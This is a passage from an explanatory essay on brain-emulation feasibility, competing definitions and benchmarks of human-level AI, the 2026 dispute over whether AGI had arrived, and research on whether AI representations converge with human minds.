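Proofreading has been the main expense. Zanichelli and colleagues put the cost of each reconstructed neuron at about $16,500 for the original worm and roughly $100 for recent work on young zebrafish. Schons reports in *Building Brains on a Computer* that the Wellcome Trust estimated in 2023 that imaging a whole mouse brain of 70 million neurons would cost $200 million to $300 million, and human proofreading another $7 billion to $21 billion. That is $100 to $300 a neuron for proofreading alone. At $100 a neuron, a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion. Newer AI methods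 make far fewer tracing errors, and Zanichelli and colleagues say these methods bring proofreading costs down to about the cost of imaging. Storage would still be a problem, since images of a human brain would take up at least 2 zettabytes, enough to fill two billion one-terabyte drives.

### Why a wiring diagram is not a working emulation

The worm has the simplest nervous system in the table, and researchers have had its wiring diagram for forty years. They still can't emulate it. One can see why from the equation for a very simple model neuron:

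τᵢ dVᵢ/dt = −(Vᵢ − V₀) + Σⱼ wᵢⱼ sⱼ(t)

Here Vᵢ is the voltage of neuron i, which drifts back towards a resting value V₀ at a speed set by τᵢ. The signal from neuron j is sⱼ, and wᵢⱼ is the strength of its effect, which is negative if j inhibits i. When the voltage reaches a threshold, the neuron fires and its voltage resets. A connectome shows which neurons connect to i and by how many synapses. It does not directly show the strengths, time constants or thresholds, because these depend on molecules that electron microscopes mostly don't reveal. Real neurons are more complicated than this, and many of the worm's neurons don't fire but pass on graded signals.

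Some signals between neurons also bypass the wiring. Francesco Randi and colleagues (2023) activated neurons in the worm's head one at a time with light and recorded how the others responded, covering 23,433 pairs. The signals often didn't follow the routes expected from the anatomy, partly because neurons also release chemicals that act on distant cells without a synapse. As of the 2025 report, no simulation of the worm included neuropeptides, a large family of these chemicals.

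Modellers fill the gaps by adjusting the unknown numbers until the model behaves like the animal. BAAIWorm, published in 2024, simulates 136 of the worm's neurons in detail and a body with 96 muscles, and it crawls in a realistic zigzag towards a chemical. Its makers chose the synaptic strengths to match recorded activity. But many different sets of strengths can match the same recordings, and a wrong set may fail as soon as the simulated worm does something else. Its makers have yet to show that it can do much besides crawl.

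Results for the fly are better. Philip Shiu and colleagues (2024) modeled its whole brain with neurons nearly as simple as the one above, using the connectome and software predictions of which neurons excite others and which inhibit them. The model correctly predicted neurons involved in feeding and grooming. Wiring evidently carries a lot of information about some circuits, even when every model neuron has the same time constant and threshold. But predicting which neurons take part in a reflex is much easier than reproducing a fly's everyday behavior or what it learns.

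More recordings of neural activity would help determine the missing numbers. Nobody has yet recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once with single-cell resolution. Recordings of zebrafish larvae come closest, covering about 80% of the brain, but they are too slow to capture individual spikes. In mammals the problem may be permanent, because a living brain is opaque and can tolerate only so much light and hardware. Structure can be mapped by slicing a dead brain, where the limit is funding. Zanichelli and colleagues therefore want to learn how structure determines function in worms, fish and flies, where researchers can measure both, and apply the result to mammals, though nobody knows whether the rules will transfer.

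The missing measurements are of ordinary physical quantities, so none of this is evidence that the brain is not a machine. It does count against the idea that emulation requires only scanning and computing power. Several groups have simulated nearly as many neurons as a human brain has, but without a human connectome they had to make up the connections.

### Whether evolution was lucky

The evolution argument treats human intelligence as evidence that intelligence is not too hard to produce. In the 2012 symposium, Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom examined the objection that evolution may almost never produce intelligence and that Earth may have been extraordinarily lucky. Even then, people would find that intelligence had evolved on their own planet, because planets where it didn't evolve have no observers.

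Suppose intelligence evolves on either one suitable planet in a thousand or one in a trillion, and the universe is so large that it evolves somewhere in either case. Every observer will then find that intelligence evolved on their own planet. This observation has a probability of 1 under both hypotheses, so it does not change the odds between them.

One reply is to adopt the self-indication assumption, under which people should favour hypotheses in proportion to the number of observers they imply. Easy produces a billion times as many intelligent species as Hard, so someone who began by thinking Hard a million times more likely would end up thinking Easy a thousand times more likely. Chalmers is fairly sympathetic to this. But the assumption supports strong conclusions with very little evidence. If one theory of the cosmos implied a trillion times as many observers as its rival, people should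 be nearly certain of it before making any astronomical observations. Bostrom himself had pressed this objection in 2002.

Evidence from other animals doesn't depend on settling that dispute. Octopuses solve puzzles and learn quickly, yet their last common ancestor with humans lived more than 500 million years ago and had at most a very simple nervous system. The selection effect guarantees that observers will find intelligence in their own line of descent, but not that they will also find it in molluscs. Octopuses are therefore evidence that getting from simple nervous systems to fairly capable ones is not a fluke. They provide little evidence about the step from capable animals to ones that do science, because that step happened only once on Earth.

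Even if evolution was not lucky, it had hundreds of millions of years and enormous populations. Chalmers answers that engineers can take a different route, since they need only a process similar enough to produce an intelligent system. He would be surprised if they couldn't manage it within centuries, but admits that he has no conclusive argument. He gives the evolution argument a secondary role and rests the equivalence premise mainly on emulation. That was the right choice, because the brain exists however lucky evolution was, and researchers can take it apart.

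### Possibility and dates

The emulation argument strongly supports the claim that human-level machines are possible in principle. Anyone who rejects it has to hold that the brain does something no artificial system could do, and the arguments for that are weak. The philosophical arguments are little help in predicting when people could build such a machine.

Chalmers allowed most of a century to simulate cells, their connections and their plasticity, a second century for whatever else matters inside the brain, and a third for the body and its surroundings. He called these "seat-of-the-pants estimates". The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* gives a shorter estimate, describing human brain emulation as "a matter of when, not if", and probably a few decades away. The web summary of the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* suggests that faithful emulations of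 brains with under a million neurons, such as those of flies and bees, might be possible within the decade for a few hundred million dollars.

Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, simulated many histories with different assumptions about funding, scanning, computing and neuroscience. He found a significant chance of emulation before 2064 if it is feasible. Someone who thinks emulation has a 50% chance of being feasible, and a 60% chance of arriving by then if it is, should give it only a 30% chance of arriving by 2064. Progress also depends on money and people, and in 2025 Zanichelli and colleagues estimated that fewer than 500 people worldwide were working directly on brain emulation.

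A late date for brain emulation would not imply a late date for human-level AI, because machine learning does not require scanning brains and has attracted far more money. Developers may well reach human-level AI through machine learning while neuroscientists are still trying to emulate a mouse brain.

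## What "human-level" means and whether it can be measured

An accurate emulation of a human brain would be human-level almost by definition, but a trained network might not be, so it has to be compared with people. That requires choosing which people, which tasks and what conditions to use. Chalmers used the average human as his standard. Others have used a skilled professional, a well-educated adult or most of the workforce, and a system can meet one of these standards while failing another.

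The term "artificial general intelligence" doesn't settle what "human-level" means, because by 2026 leading AI organisations were using it in incompatible ways. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) traces the term to a 1997 paper by the physicist Mark Gubrud, who meant systems that rival the brain in complexity and speed and could replace human intelligence in almost any operation. Hardly anyone noticed the paper. The AI researcher Shane Legg suggested the same phrase as a book title a few years later without knowing about Gubrud's paper, according to Huxiu's *GPT-6能力显著提升但业界仍未就AGI达成共识* (2026), an article on a Chinese technology site.

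### Imitation and employment

In 1950 Alan Turing proposed replacing the question of whether machines can think with an imitation game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Turing predicted that in about fifty years a machine would play so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying it after five minutes.

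Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen ran the game with five-minute conversations in 2025. When they told OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to play a particular kind of person, interrogators took it for the human 73% of the time. Without those instructions the figure was 36%, which still meets Turing's forecast. But success in the game shows only that a machine can hold an ordinary conversation, and interrogators find out only what they think to ask. The game also penalises a machine for exceeding human ability, because multiplying two long numbers instantly would give it away.

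In 2005 the AI researcher Nils Nilsson proposed an employment test, in which AI programs have to do the jobs that people ordinarily do for pay. He would measure progress towards human-level AI by the fraction of those jobs that machines could do acceptably. The test includes physical jobs, and a machine passes if it is good enough to employ, even if people are better.

OpenAI's charter, as quoted by Business Standard, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This is stricter than Nilsson's test because the system must do better than people and work largely without direction. It is also vaguer, since "most" could refer to the number of jobs, the hours people spend on them or the wages they earn. Which work is most valuable may also change, because when machines take over a kind of work its price tends to fall, leaving more of the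 economic value in work that machines can't do.

A purely financial definition is worse. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) discusses one that OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly used, under which AGI is AI that can generate $100 billion in profit. The paper objects that the iPhone has earned billions without being generally intelligent.

### A formula for universal intelligence

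Legg and Marcus Hutter wanted a definition that didn't mention people at all. In 2007 they defined the intelligence of an agent π as

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ), summed over every μ in E

An agent is any rule that chooses the next action from everything the agent has observed and done so far. Each environment μ responds to an action with an observation and a reward. E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1. V(π, μ) is the total reward agent π can expect in μ, and K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates μ. Υ, the Greek capital upsilon, is the agent's final score.

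The factor 2^(−K(μ)) gives simple environments more weight. An environment that takes 10 bits to describe has a weight of 1/1,024, while one that takes 20 bits has a weight of about 1/1,000,000. An agent therefore scores well by succeeding in many environments, especially simple ones, and a program that can only play chess scores almost zero.

The formula doesn't define a human level. Defining one would require measuring people's scores, which nobody can do because no program can calculate K for every environment. K also depends on the programming language. Jan Leike and Hutter showed in 2015 that for any agent a computer can run, some contrived language gives that agent nearly the highest possible score. Very few of the environments in E resemble the world people live in, so a person might do badly. José Hernández-Orallo and David Dowe designed a more practical test related to the formula,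 which AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) includes in a survey of proposed tests. Their test generates interactive environments automatically and can accommodate agents that work at very different speeds.

### Levels of AGI and tests from psychology

In 2023, Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a series of levels in place of a single threshold. An "emerging" system is about as good as an unskilled person or somewhat better. A "competent" one reaches at least the median of skilled adults, an "expert" the 90th percentile and a "virtuoso" the 99th, while a "superhuman" system outperforms everyone. Morris and colleagues applied the levels separately to narrow and general systems, rating the chess computer Deep Blue a narrow virtuoso and the ChatGPT of 2023 an emerging AGI.

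Skilled adults are people who have the relevant skill, so a translation system is compared with translators. A competent AGI must match skilled adults in most of a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills, which is a much higher standard than Chalmers's average human. But Morris and colleagues did not specify the tasks. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* tries to fill this gap with a taxonomy of the human cognitive abilities that a system should match.

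Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI as AI that matches or exceeds a well-educated adult in both the range of its mental abilities and its skill in using them. They based their list of abilities on Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which divides intelligence into broad abilities and many narrower ones. The theory grew out of work over the past century in which psychologists gave people large batteries of tests and used statistics to find which results correlate. Hendrycks and colleagues chose ten broad abilities, weighted each at 10%, and adapted the psychologists' tests for AI.

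| Ability (maximum 10% each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Storing long-term memories | 0% | 0% |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
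| Total | 27% | 57% |

Neither model earned any credit on the tests of memory storage, which include recalling the gist of a story and following a user's corrections in later sessions. Both lost points on retrieval for making things up. One example question asks for Napoleon's main strategy in his South African campaign, though he never fought there.

Hendrycks and colleagues warn that developers can hide such weaknesses with brittle workarounds. A model that can't form lasting memories can reread a very long record of its work each time, and a model with unreliable recall can look things up. But for someone who cares only about what a system can do, a workaround that succeeds is as good as the real ability, and people also keep notes and use libraries.

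Some of the choices behind the total score are hard to defend if it is meant to measure a human level. Speed counts as much as reasoning, and one speed test is drawing circles with a mouse. A score of 100% represents an unusually proficient person who has mastered every area, so many graduates would fall short. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that the theory of abilities comes from outside AI, but its users must still choose the weights, the memory conditions and the rule for combining scores. Hendrycks and colleagues leave out physical skills such as movement and touch. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) starts from the same theory but gives those skills half the total weight, so a system with perfect reasoning and no body would score 50%.

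### How the rule changes the ranking

Consider two invented systems. The figures for each ability show the percentage of adults that the system outperforms, so 50 is the human median.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Recalling facts | 99 | 60 |
| Mathematics | 98 | 58 |
| Writing | 95 | 55 |
| Planning | 40 | 52 |
| Learning from experience | 8 | 45 |
| Average | 68 | 54 |
| Minimum | 8 | 45 |
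| Abilities above the human median | 3 | 4 |

System A has the higher average, but B has the higher minimum and more abilities above the median. Which system counts as human-level also depends on the rule. Both qualify if the average must exceed 50, only B qualifies if four of the five abilities must, and neither qualifies if all five must.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects to averages because they let a strength make up for a complete failure elsewhere. He uses a family of means,

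M = [ (s₁^p + s₂^p + … + sₙ^p) / n ]^(1/p)

where s₁ to sₙ are the scores and p controls how much strengths can compensate for weaknesses. At p = 1 this is the ordinary average. As p approaches 0 it becomes the geometric mean, and as p goes to minus infinity it approaches the lowest score. Fourati's own measure averages M over all values of p from −1 to 1, and by this measure GPT-4 gets 7% and GPT-5 gets 24%.

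A single zero has a large effect under such rules. GPT-5's geometric mean is zero because it scored zero on storing memories. Fourati reports 16%, but only because he replaces zeros with a tiny positive number. If GPT-5's storage score rose to 30% of the maximum and nothing else changed, its average would rise from 57% to 60%, while its geometric mean would rise from zero to about 54%. Fourati thinks his measure is more realistic partly because GPT-5's 24% on it is close to its scores of 10% to 18% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning. This is weak support because the two percentages measure different things and could easily be close by chance.

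The case for emphasising the weakest ability is that it can hold back all the others, which is true of some tasks. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) describes a legal benchmark on which a submission with one invented citation scores zero on the main measure, however good the rest is. But a general definition of intelligence based on the weakest ability gives strange results for people. A deaf mathematician would fail to meet it, and so would Henry Molaison, who could hardly form any new long-term memories after brain surgery in 1953. He scored an above-average 112 on an IQ test two years later, but he could never live independently again. Whether someone like Molaison counts as having human-level intelligence depends on whether the question is about reasoning or about holding down a job.

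The sensible rule therefore depends on the purpose. A system's weakest relevant ability matters most when it must do an entire job alone, but its strengths matter more when people can make up for its weaknesses. In that case, A may be worth far more than B.

### Whether intelligence has a single scale

Some critics think no choice of rule would help, because "human-level" assumes a scale that doesn't exist. The computer scientist Nick Szabo argued in 2011 that computers had taken over human abilities one at a time, beginning with arithmetic, and had far exceeded people at each. He doubted that even the human mind is general. He also expected specialised machines to beat any general one in the marketplace, just as specialised workers outproduce people who do everything for themselves.

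Szabo's economic prediction has not held up well. Companies now sell general models that can each translate, write code and draft contracts, and these have replaced many programs built for only one of those tasks. Specialised systems still perform better in some areas, such as predicting protein shapes.

Kevin Kelly, a writer on technology, argued in 2017 that intelligence has many dimensions, so "smarter than humans" has no meaning. A squirrel can remember where it buried thousands of nuts, which few people could do, but that doesn't make squirrels more or less intelligent than people overall.

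Kelly is right that two mixed profiles have no natural order, as the invented example shows. But a system that outperformed people on every dimension would rank higher under any weighting. Good's ultraintelligent machine is such a system by definition, so the objection weakens the idea of a human level more than the idea of superintelligence.

In December 2025 Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, said that general intelligence does not exist and that human intelligence is extremely specialised. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He said that no finite system can be best at everything, but that the brain can in principle learn anything computable if it has enough time, memory and data. He pointed out that people invented chess and the jumbo jet with brains that had evolved for hunting and gathering.

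LeCun answered by calculating that brains can implement only an infinitesimal share of possible visual tasks. If the optic nerve has a million fibres, each either on or off, then a visual task with a yes-or-no answer is a function from a million bits to one bit, and there are 2^(2^1,000,000) such functions. Describing a brain with 10¹⁴ synapses at 32 bits each takes 3.2 × 10¹⁵ bits, so brains can implement at most 2^(3.2 × 10¹⁵) of these functions.

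The arithmetic is correct, but nearly all those functions are patternless, and no machine that fits in the universe could compute more than a tiny share of them either. Guerzhoy's point about photographs applies here too, because real tasks have structure that makes them easier. LeCun said the disagreement was partly about vocabulary, since he objected to using "general" to mean "human-level". Hassabis's sense of "general" is more useful for forecasting, because what matters is how many tasks a system can learn that people care about.

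Chalmers's reformulation avoids the scale because it needs only a self-amplifying capacity G and a capacity H that rises with it. He adds that this link has to hold only for some type of system that people can build, not for all possible minds. H also doesn't have to rise with G directly, as long as the ability to create systems that have H does. For example, a better designer may be no happier but may be better at designing happy systems.

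Hendrycks and colleagues similarly distinguish AGI from "recursive AI", which can do all AI research without human input and produce markedly better systems. They say that some strategically important kinds of AI could arrive before or after AGI. A recursive AI could still score zero on auditory processing, so a low AGI score does not guarantee that an intelligence explosion is far off.

Some evidence also suggests that a single scale captures something real about AI models. David Ilić and Gilles Gignac (2024) analysed the scores of 591 language models on 12 tests of knowledge, reading, mathematics and reasoning. Models that did well on one test tended to do well on the others, much as people do, and larger models generally scored higher. A general score can exist alongside a detailed profile. *If Intelligence Isn't Binary, What Is It?*, by luccogzest, notes that a standard adult intelligence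 test reports five separate abilities as well as an overall IQ.

These correlations make it reasonable to call one model more capable than another, but they don't show where people belong on the scale. Developers build language models by similar methods and from similar data, so more computation may raise all their scores together. People have a different mixture of strengths, and a model level with them in mathematics may be far behind in memory. GPT-5, for example, got full marks in mathematics and none for storing memories.

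### The 2026 dispute over whether AGI has arrived

In February 2026 the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen and three colleagues at the University of California, San Diego, argued in a comment in *Nature* that AI already has human-level general intelligence. By this they meant competence across many areas, with enough depth in each. They argued that it does not require perfection or a humanlike mind, and that no individual is good at everything either. They thought current systems meet any reasonable standard, including Turing's.

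They have a good case if the comparison is with an ordinary person answering questions or solving self-contained problems. Their case is weaker for work that takes months and depends on remembering what happened. Much of their disagreement with Hendrycks's group is about whether a missing ability disqualifies an otherwise strong system, so better test results alone would not resolve the disagreement.

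The argument intensified on 3 September, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and the company's president, Greg Brockman, ended the press briefing by saying "Welcome to the AGI era". Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* reports that Brockman personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra qualified. OpenAI did not formally claim in its launch materials that it had reached AGI, according to Business Standard. Hindustan Times' *GPT-6 Astra* says that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had reportedly called AGI "a very poorly defined term" days before. Huxiu reports that when a journalist asked whether this was an official declaration, Brockman answered that AGI was no longer tied to the company's agreement with Microsoft and had become more of a guiding idea.

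Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, then said that AGI had arrived. AGI Society notes that neither he nor Brockman gave a definition or a threshold. It also warns against combining the achievements of several systems. OpenAI had announced a proposed solution to a famous problem about fluid flow, but a more capable model than Astra had produced it, and Astra had only helped to formalise and check it.

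Astra does less well by the charter's definition than by Brockman's. OpenAI reported that it scored 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam, a set of realistic professional tasks, and 41.4% on AutomationBench, which tests business processes with several steps. Neither figure comes with a human score for comparison, but both are hard to reconcile with outperforming people at most valuable work. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that in tests by the firm Artificial Analysis, Astra's overall score was no higher than its predecessor's, and it fell in the rankings on workplace tasks from 44 occupations. Huxiu describes a San Francisco shop run by AI that lost $62,000 in its first four months after falling behind on the rent and approving staff leave too freely.

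Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of AI companies, answered Huang with a test that he and the policy researcher Miles Brundage had devised. The test has ten very different tasks, and they would take success at eight as strong evidence of general intelligence. One task is to write a book good enough to win a Pulitzer Prize. Hardly any human could pass the test, so failing it doesn't show that a system is below the human level.

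The most impressive evidence for Astra came from ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar game-like environments, all of which people can solve. The player gets no instructions and has to work out the rules and the goal by exploring, then plan how to reach it. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the foundation reports that Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels.

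Its score depended on the harness, the software that connects a model to the test. The Standard harness carries forward the notes a model saves. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's internal reasoning between requests and condenses long records so the model can reuse earlier work. ARC Prize ran both at several reasoning-effort settings, which control how much the model reasons before it acts.

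| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Astra's best scores on the same day were therefore 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with the other. If the human level were set at 90%, Astra would have reached it with only the second harness. More effort helped a great deal when the model had only its notes, but made little difference when it kept its reasoning.

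Live Science's critics treat 62.7% as the fair figure because every developer's model can use the Standard harness. That makes it the better score for comparing models, but the higher score is also reasonable for comparing Astra with people, since human players remember their reasoning from one move to the next too. ARC Prize declined to call Astra AGI, because the test environments are closed and follow fixed rules, unlike the real world.

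Live Science also reports that the figure in OpenAI's draft announcement changed from 98.6% to 99.9%. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, doctoral researchers at Stanford, described the company's changing results as "benchmaxxing", or rerunning tests under slightly different conditions to get the highest score. ARC Prize's results include both numbers, at different effort settings, so OpenAI may simply have switched to the higher one. The 1.3-point gap hardly matters here, but choosing the best of several runs could easily decide whether a system passes a test with a fixed threshold.

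Claims about newer models have been more qualified. Ethan Mollick, who studies how people use AI at work, defined AGI in One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* as AI that is as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer. He called Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI by that definition, because it still fell well behind people in parts of many tasks.

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. The September results appear to be the latest for the Astra line on ARC-AGI-3, but IBTimes UK reports that the new model scored 5.2 points higher than the original on Agents' Last Exam. On a test of financial and government spreadsheets, it answered 62.5% of the questions correctly on all five attempts. Its average on single attempts must be at least that high, and could be as high as about 91% if every question were equally hard. An employer might care about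 the single-attempt average if they can check the answers, but would otherwise want to know how often the model is right every time.

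## Whether AI becomes more like a human mind as it improves

A high test score shows that a system gets answers right, but not how it gets them. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, adds 36 and 59 correctly using a method that schools don't teach. The method often doesn't matter, but it matters a great deal for predicting what a system will do in situations nobody has tested. If AI comes to work more like a human mind as it improves, psychologists already know a lot about future systems. Otherwise, a system could match people on every test and still make mistakes that no person would make.

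### The space of possible minds

In 1984 the philosopher Aaron Sloman argued that asking whether something has a mind is too crude a question. He wanted researchers to map the space of possible minds, which includes people, other animals and machines that nobody has built. Minds differ in many separate abilities, and one design change can add or remove an ability all at once, so he did not picture this space as a smooth scale running up to humans. The cognitive scientist Murray Shanahan later drew a simpler map with two axes, how humanlike a being's behaviour is and its capacity for consciousness. On his map, a machine could behave almost exactly like a person without having any experience, and a being with a rich inner life could behave so strangely that people failed to recognise it as a mind.

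Human minds occupy only a tiny part of the space of possible minds, as Chalmers said. AI may still end up near them, because developers keep the systems that succeed in the world people live in, and there may be only a few good ways to represent that world. But a network trained on trillions of words has no body, no childhood and no need to eat, so it could easily arrive at different solutions.

Both expectations can be right about different features of the same system. Octopuses and vertebrates separately evolved eyes with a lens that focuses an image on a sheet of light-sensitive cells. In the octopus those cells face the light, while in people they sit behind a layer of nerve fibres. The physics of light favoured a lens in both cases, but the position of the nerve fibres depended on how each lineage happened to evolve.

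### Whether networks converge on one picture of the world

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) make the best-known case for convergence in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. They propose that neural networks trained on different data, for different purposes, are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's prisoners, who see only shadows on the wall of a cave. In the analogy, photographs and sentences are the shadows, and a network that learns from enough of either should recover a model of the world that produced them.

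A network turns each input into a long list of numbers, its representation of that input. Nobody can compare two networks' lists directly, because the lists may have different lengths and the same position may stand for different things. Huh and colleagues instead compared which inputs each network treats as similar. For every input i, they found the k inputs whose representations lie nearest to it in network A, called N_A(i), and did the same for network B. The score is the average share of neighbours that the networks have in common:

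overlap = average over i of |N_A(i) ∩ N_B(i)| / k

They applied this measure to 78 vision models. The models that did well on a broad set of visual tasks resembled one another more than the weak ones did. They then gave language models captions from Wikipedia and vision models the matching pictures. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more closely its neighbours matched those of the vision models, although its training included no pictures. Language models that matched a particular vision model more closely also did better on tests of common sense and mathematics.

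Huh and colleagues explain this by arguing that fewer representations are good enough for a hundred tasks than for one, and that a larger network is more likely to be able to express the best of them. They accept that the senses set a limit, since touch can convey an object's shape but not its colour.

Huh and colleagues found that the agreement between language and vision was well above chance but small. The best score was about 0.16, using ten neighbours and roughly a thousand pairs of pictures and captions. This means that, on average, fewer than two of the ten neighbours matched, compared with about 0.1 expected by chance. They left open whether the remaining gap is noise or a real difference.

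Some of the wider evidence for convergence turned out to come from the way researchers measured it. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, identified two ways in which large networks look alike even when they have nothing in common. One is width, the number of values in each representation. Many similarity measures add up the correlations between every value in one network and every value in the other. If the networks are unrelated, with widths d₁ and d₂, and researchers test them on n inputs, the squared correlations still add up on average to

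d₁d₂ / (n − 1)

under simple assumptions. Wider networks therefore get higher scores by chance unless the number of inputs grows too. The other problem is depth. Researchers usually compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two networks of 12 layers offer 144 chances of a good match, and two of 48 layers offer 2,304.

Gröger and colleagues corrected for both by shuffling the data so that each caption went with the wrong picture. They recalculated the score many times, repeating the search for the best pair of layers each time, and counted only similarity above what shuffled data could plausibly produce. Most of the apparent convergence in the overall layout of representations disappeared. Different networks still placed the same items near each other, but not at the same distances.

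The main result of Huh and colleagues still holds, because their preferred measure was counting neighbours, which network width hardly affects. But that result is much weaker than a finding that networks share a model of reality. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) adds that a model's performance is linked to its similarity to other models only when similarity is measured by counting neighbours.

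Philosophers have questioned whether any such score could support the Platonic claim. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that representations align but objects that the supposed endpoint, a probability distribution over events, isn't a representation, so representations can't converge to it. Huh and colleagues could answer that networks converge on a way of representing the distribution, but they would then have to say what that way is. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises the disjunction problem. Suppose part of a network activates for foxes and also for red dogs at dusk. It might represent foxes and sometimes make mistakes, or it might correctly represent "fox or red dog at dusk". A second network with the same pattern would match it perfectly, but the match wouldn't show which description is right. To find out, researchers would have to study what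 each network does with the information.

The bigger difficulty is that networks could converge with one another and still not resemble people. People also took the photographs and wrote the captions in the data, so the networks may pick up human interests as well as the structure of the world. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) applies the hypothesis to brains. If brains share the ideal representation, whatever pushes models towards it should also make them match brain activity better. The evidence is mixed. Early gains in image recognition made networks better at predicting the activity of cells in the visual cortex. But in 2023 Drew Linsley and colleagues found that the most accurate image-recognition networks had become worse at predicting the responses of cells in a high-level visual area of monkeys' brains.

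### Reading times

Language offers a similar test that needs only a record of how people read. People slow down at words they don't expect. Psychologists measure how unexpected a word is by its surprisal,

surprisal(w) = −log₂ P(w | the preceding words)

A word with a probability of one half has a surprisal of 1 bit, and a word with a probability of 1 in 1,024 has a surprisal of 10 bits. A language model supplies the probabilities, and researchers check how well the surprisals predict how long people spend reading each word. For years, models that predicted text better also predicted reading times better.

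Byung-Doh Oh and William Schuler showed in 2023 that this relationship reverses for larger models. They tested families of models ranging from 125 million to 66 billion parameters on two sets of reading data. Within each family, the larger models were better at predicting text but worse at predicting how long people took to read it. The larger models especially underestimated how long people spend on names. Readers slow down at an unfamiliar surname, but that name may appear thousands of times in a large model's training data.

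Later work mostly supports this explanation. In 2024, Oh, Shisen Yue and Schuler reported that the misfit is concentrated in rare words, which large models predict too easily. Tatsuki Kuribayashi and colleagues found the same year that training models to follow instructions often made the fit worse. In 2025, Christian Clark, Oh and Schuler improved the fit by making a network give more weight to recent words, much as people do when their memory of earlier words fades. All these studies used fairly small models by today's standards. Repeating the test on the leading commercial systems is hard because their developers mostly don't release the probabilities.

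The reversal makes sense given that people are worse than even quite small language models at guessing the next word of a text, as Buck Shlegeris and colleagues found in 2022. A model becomes more like a human reader as it learns ordinary grammar and vocabulary, but once it predicts better than the reader, further improvement makes it less like one. The same could happen with any ability where a human limitation shapes behaviour. At the least, an AI system that becomes superhuman at a task will make fewer of the errors that psychologists use to study how people do it.

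### Predicting human choices with Centaur

Developers can also make a model more humanlike on purpose. In *Centaur* (2024; final version in *Nature*, July 2025), Binz, Akata and colleagues trained a language model to predict what people do in psychology experiments. They wrote out 160 experiments as text, including more than 10 million choices by over 60,000 people. In a typical experiment, a participant repeatedly chooses between two slot machines and sees what each choice pays. The model reads the instructions and everything that has happened so far, then predicts which machine the person will choose next.

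Binz and colleagues started with Meta's Llama 3.1, which has 70 billion parameters. They left those parameters fixed and trained a small set of additional ones, about 0.15% as many. They then tested the result, Centaur, on participants whose data they had held back. Centaur predicted their behaviour better than both the original Llama and the specialised models that psychologists had built for particular tasks in all but one of the experiments. The published averages imply that Centaur typically gave a probability of about 64% to the choice a person made, compared with 56% for Llama and 57% for the specialised models. It also predicted behaviour well when a task had a new cover story or an additional slot machine, and on a kind of reasoning problem absent from its training. Its internal activity predicted brain scans better than Llama's did, even though it had not been trained on any.

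Llama's score is remarkable because it was trained for other purposes and still came close to models designed to describe human choices. But improving Llama to Centaur's level required training it on human behaviour. Developers who want a model that is good at programming or mathematics have no reason to train it to reproduce people's bad bets.

According to *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, Binz and colleagues consider Centaur a candidate for a unified theory of cognition. They take its success in reproducing behaviour as a sign that it works somewhat like the mind. Critics deny that this follows, because a model can predict an outcome without representing what causes it, just as a table compiled from old harbour records can predict high tide without any reference to the moon.

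Some of the critics also found behaviour that a theory of human cognition should not produce. Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues reported that Centaur could recall up to 256 digits, while most people can recall about seven. Wei Liu and Nai Ding replaced the instructions in several tasks with an order to always give a particular answer. A person would have obeyed, but Centaur often still predicted the original participants' choices. It had evidently learned patterns in the sequences of choices that didn't depend on understanding the task.

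Sabrina Namazova and colleagues also found that Centaur's behaviour differed systematically from people's when it had to make every choice in an experiment itself. In the main tests, Centaur predicts one choice at a time and is then given the person's actual choice, so its errors can't accumulate. Binz and colleagues had got better results in some simulations of whole experiments, so the outcome depends on the task.

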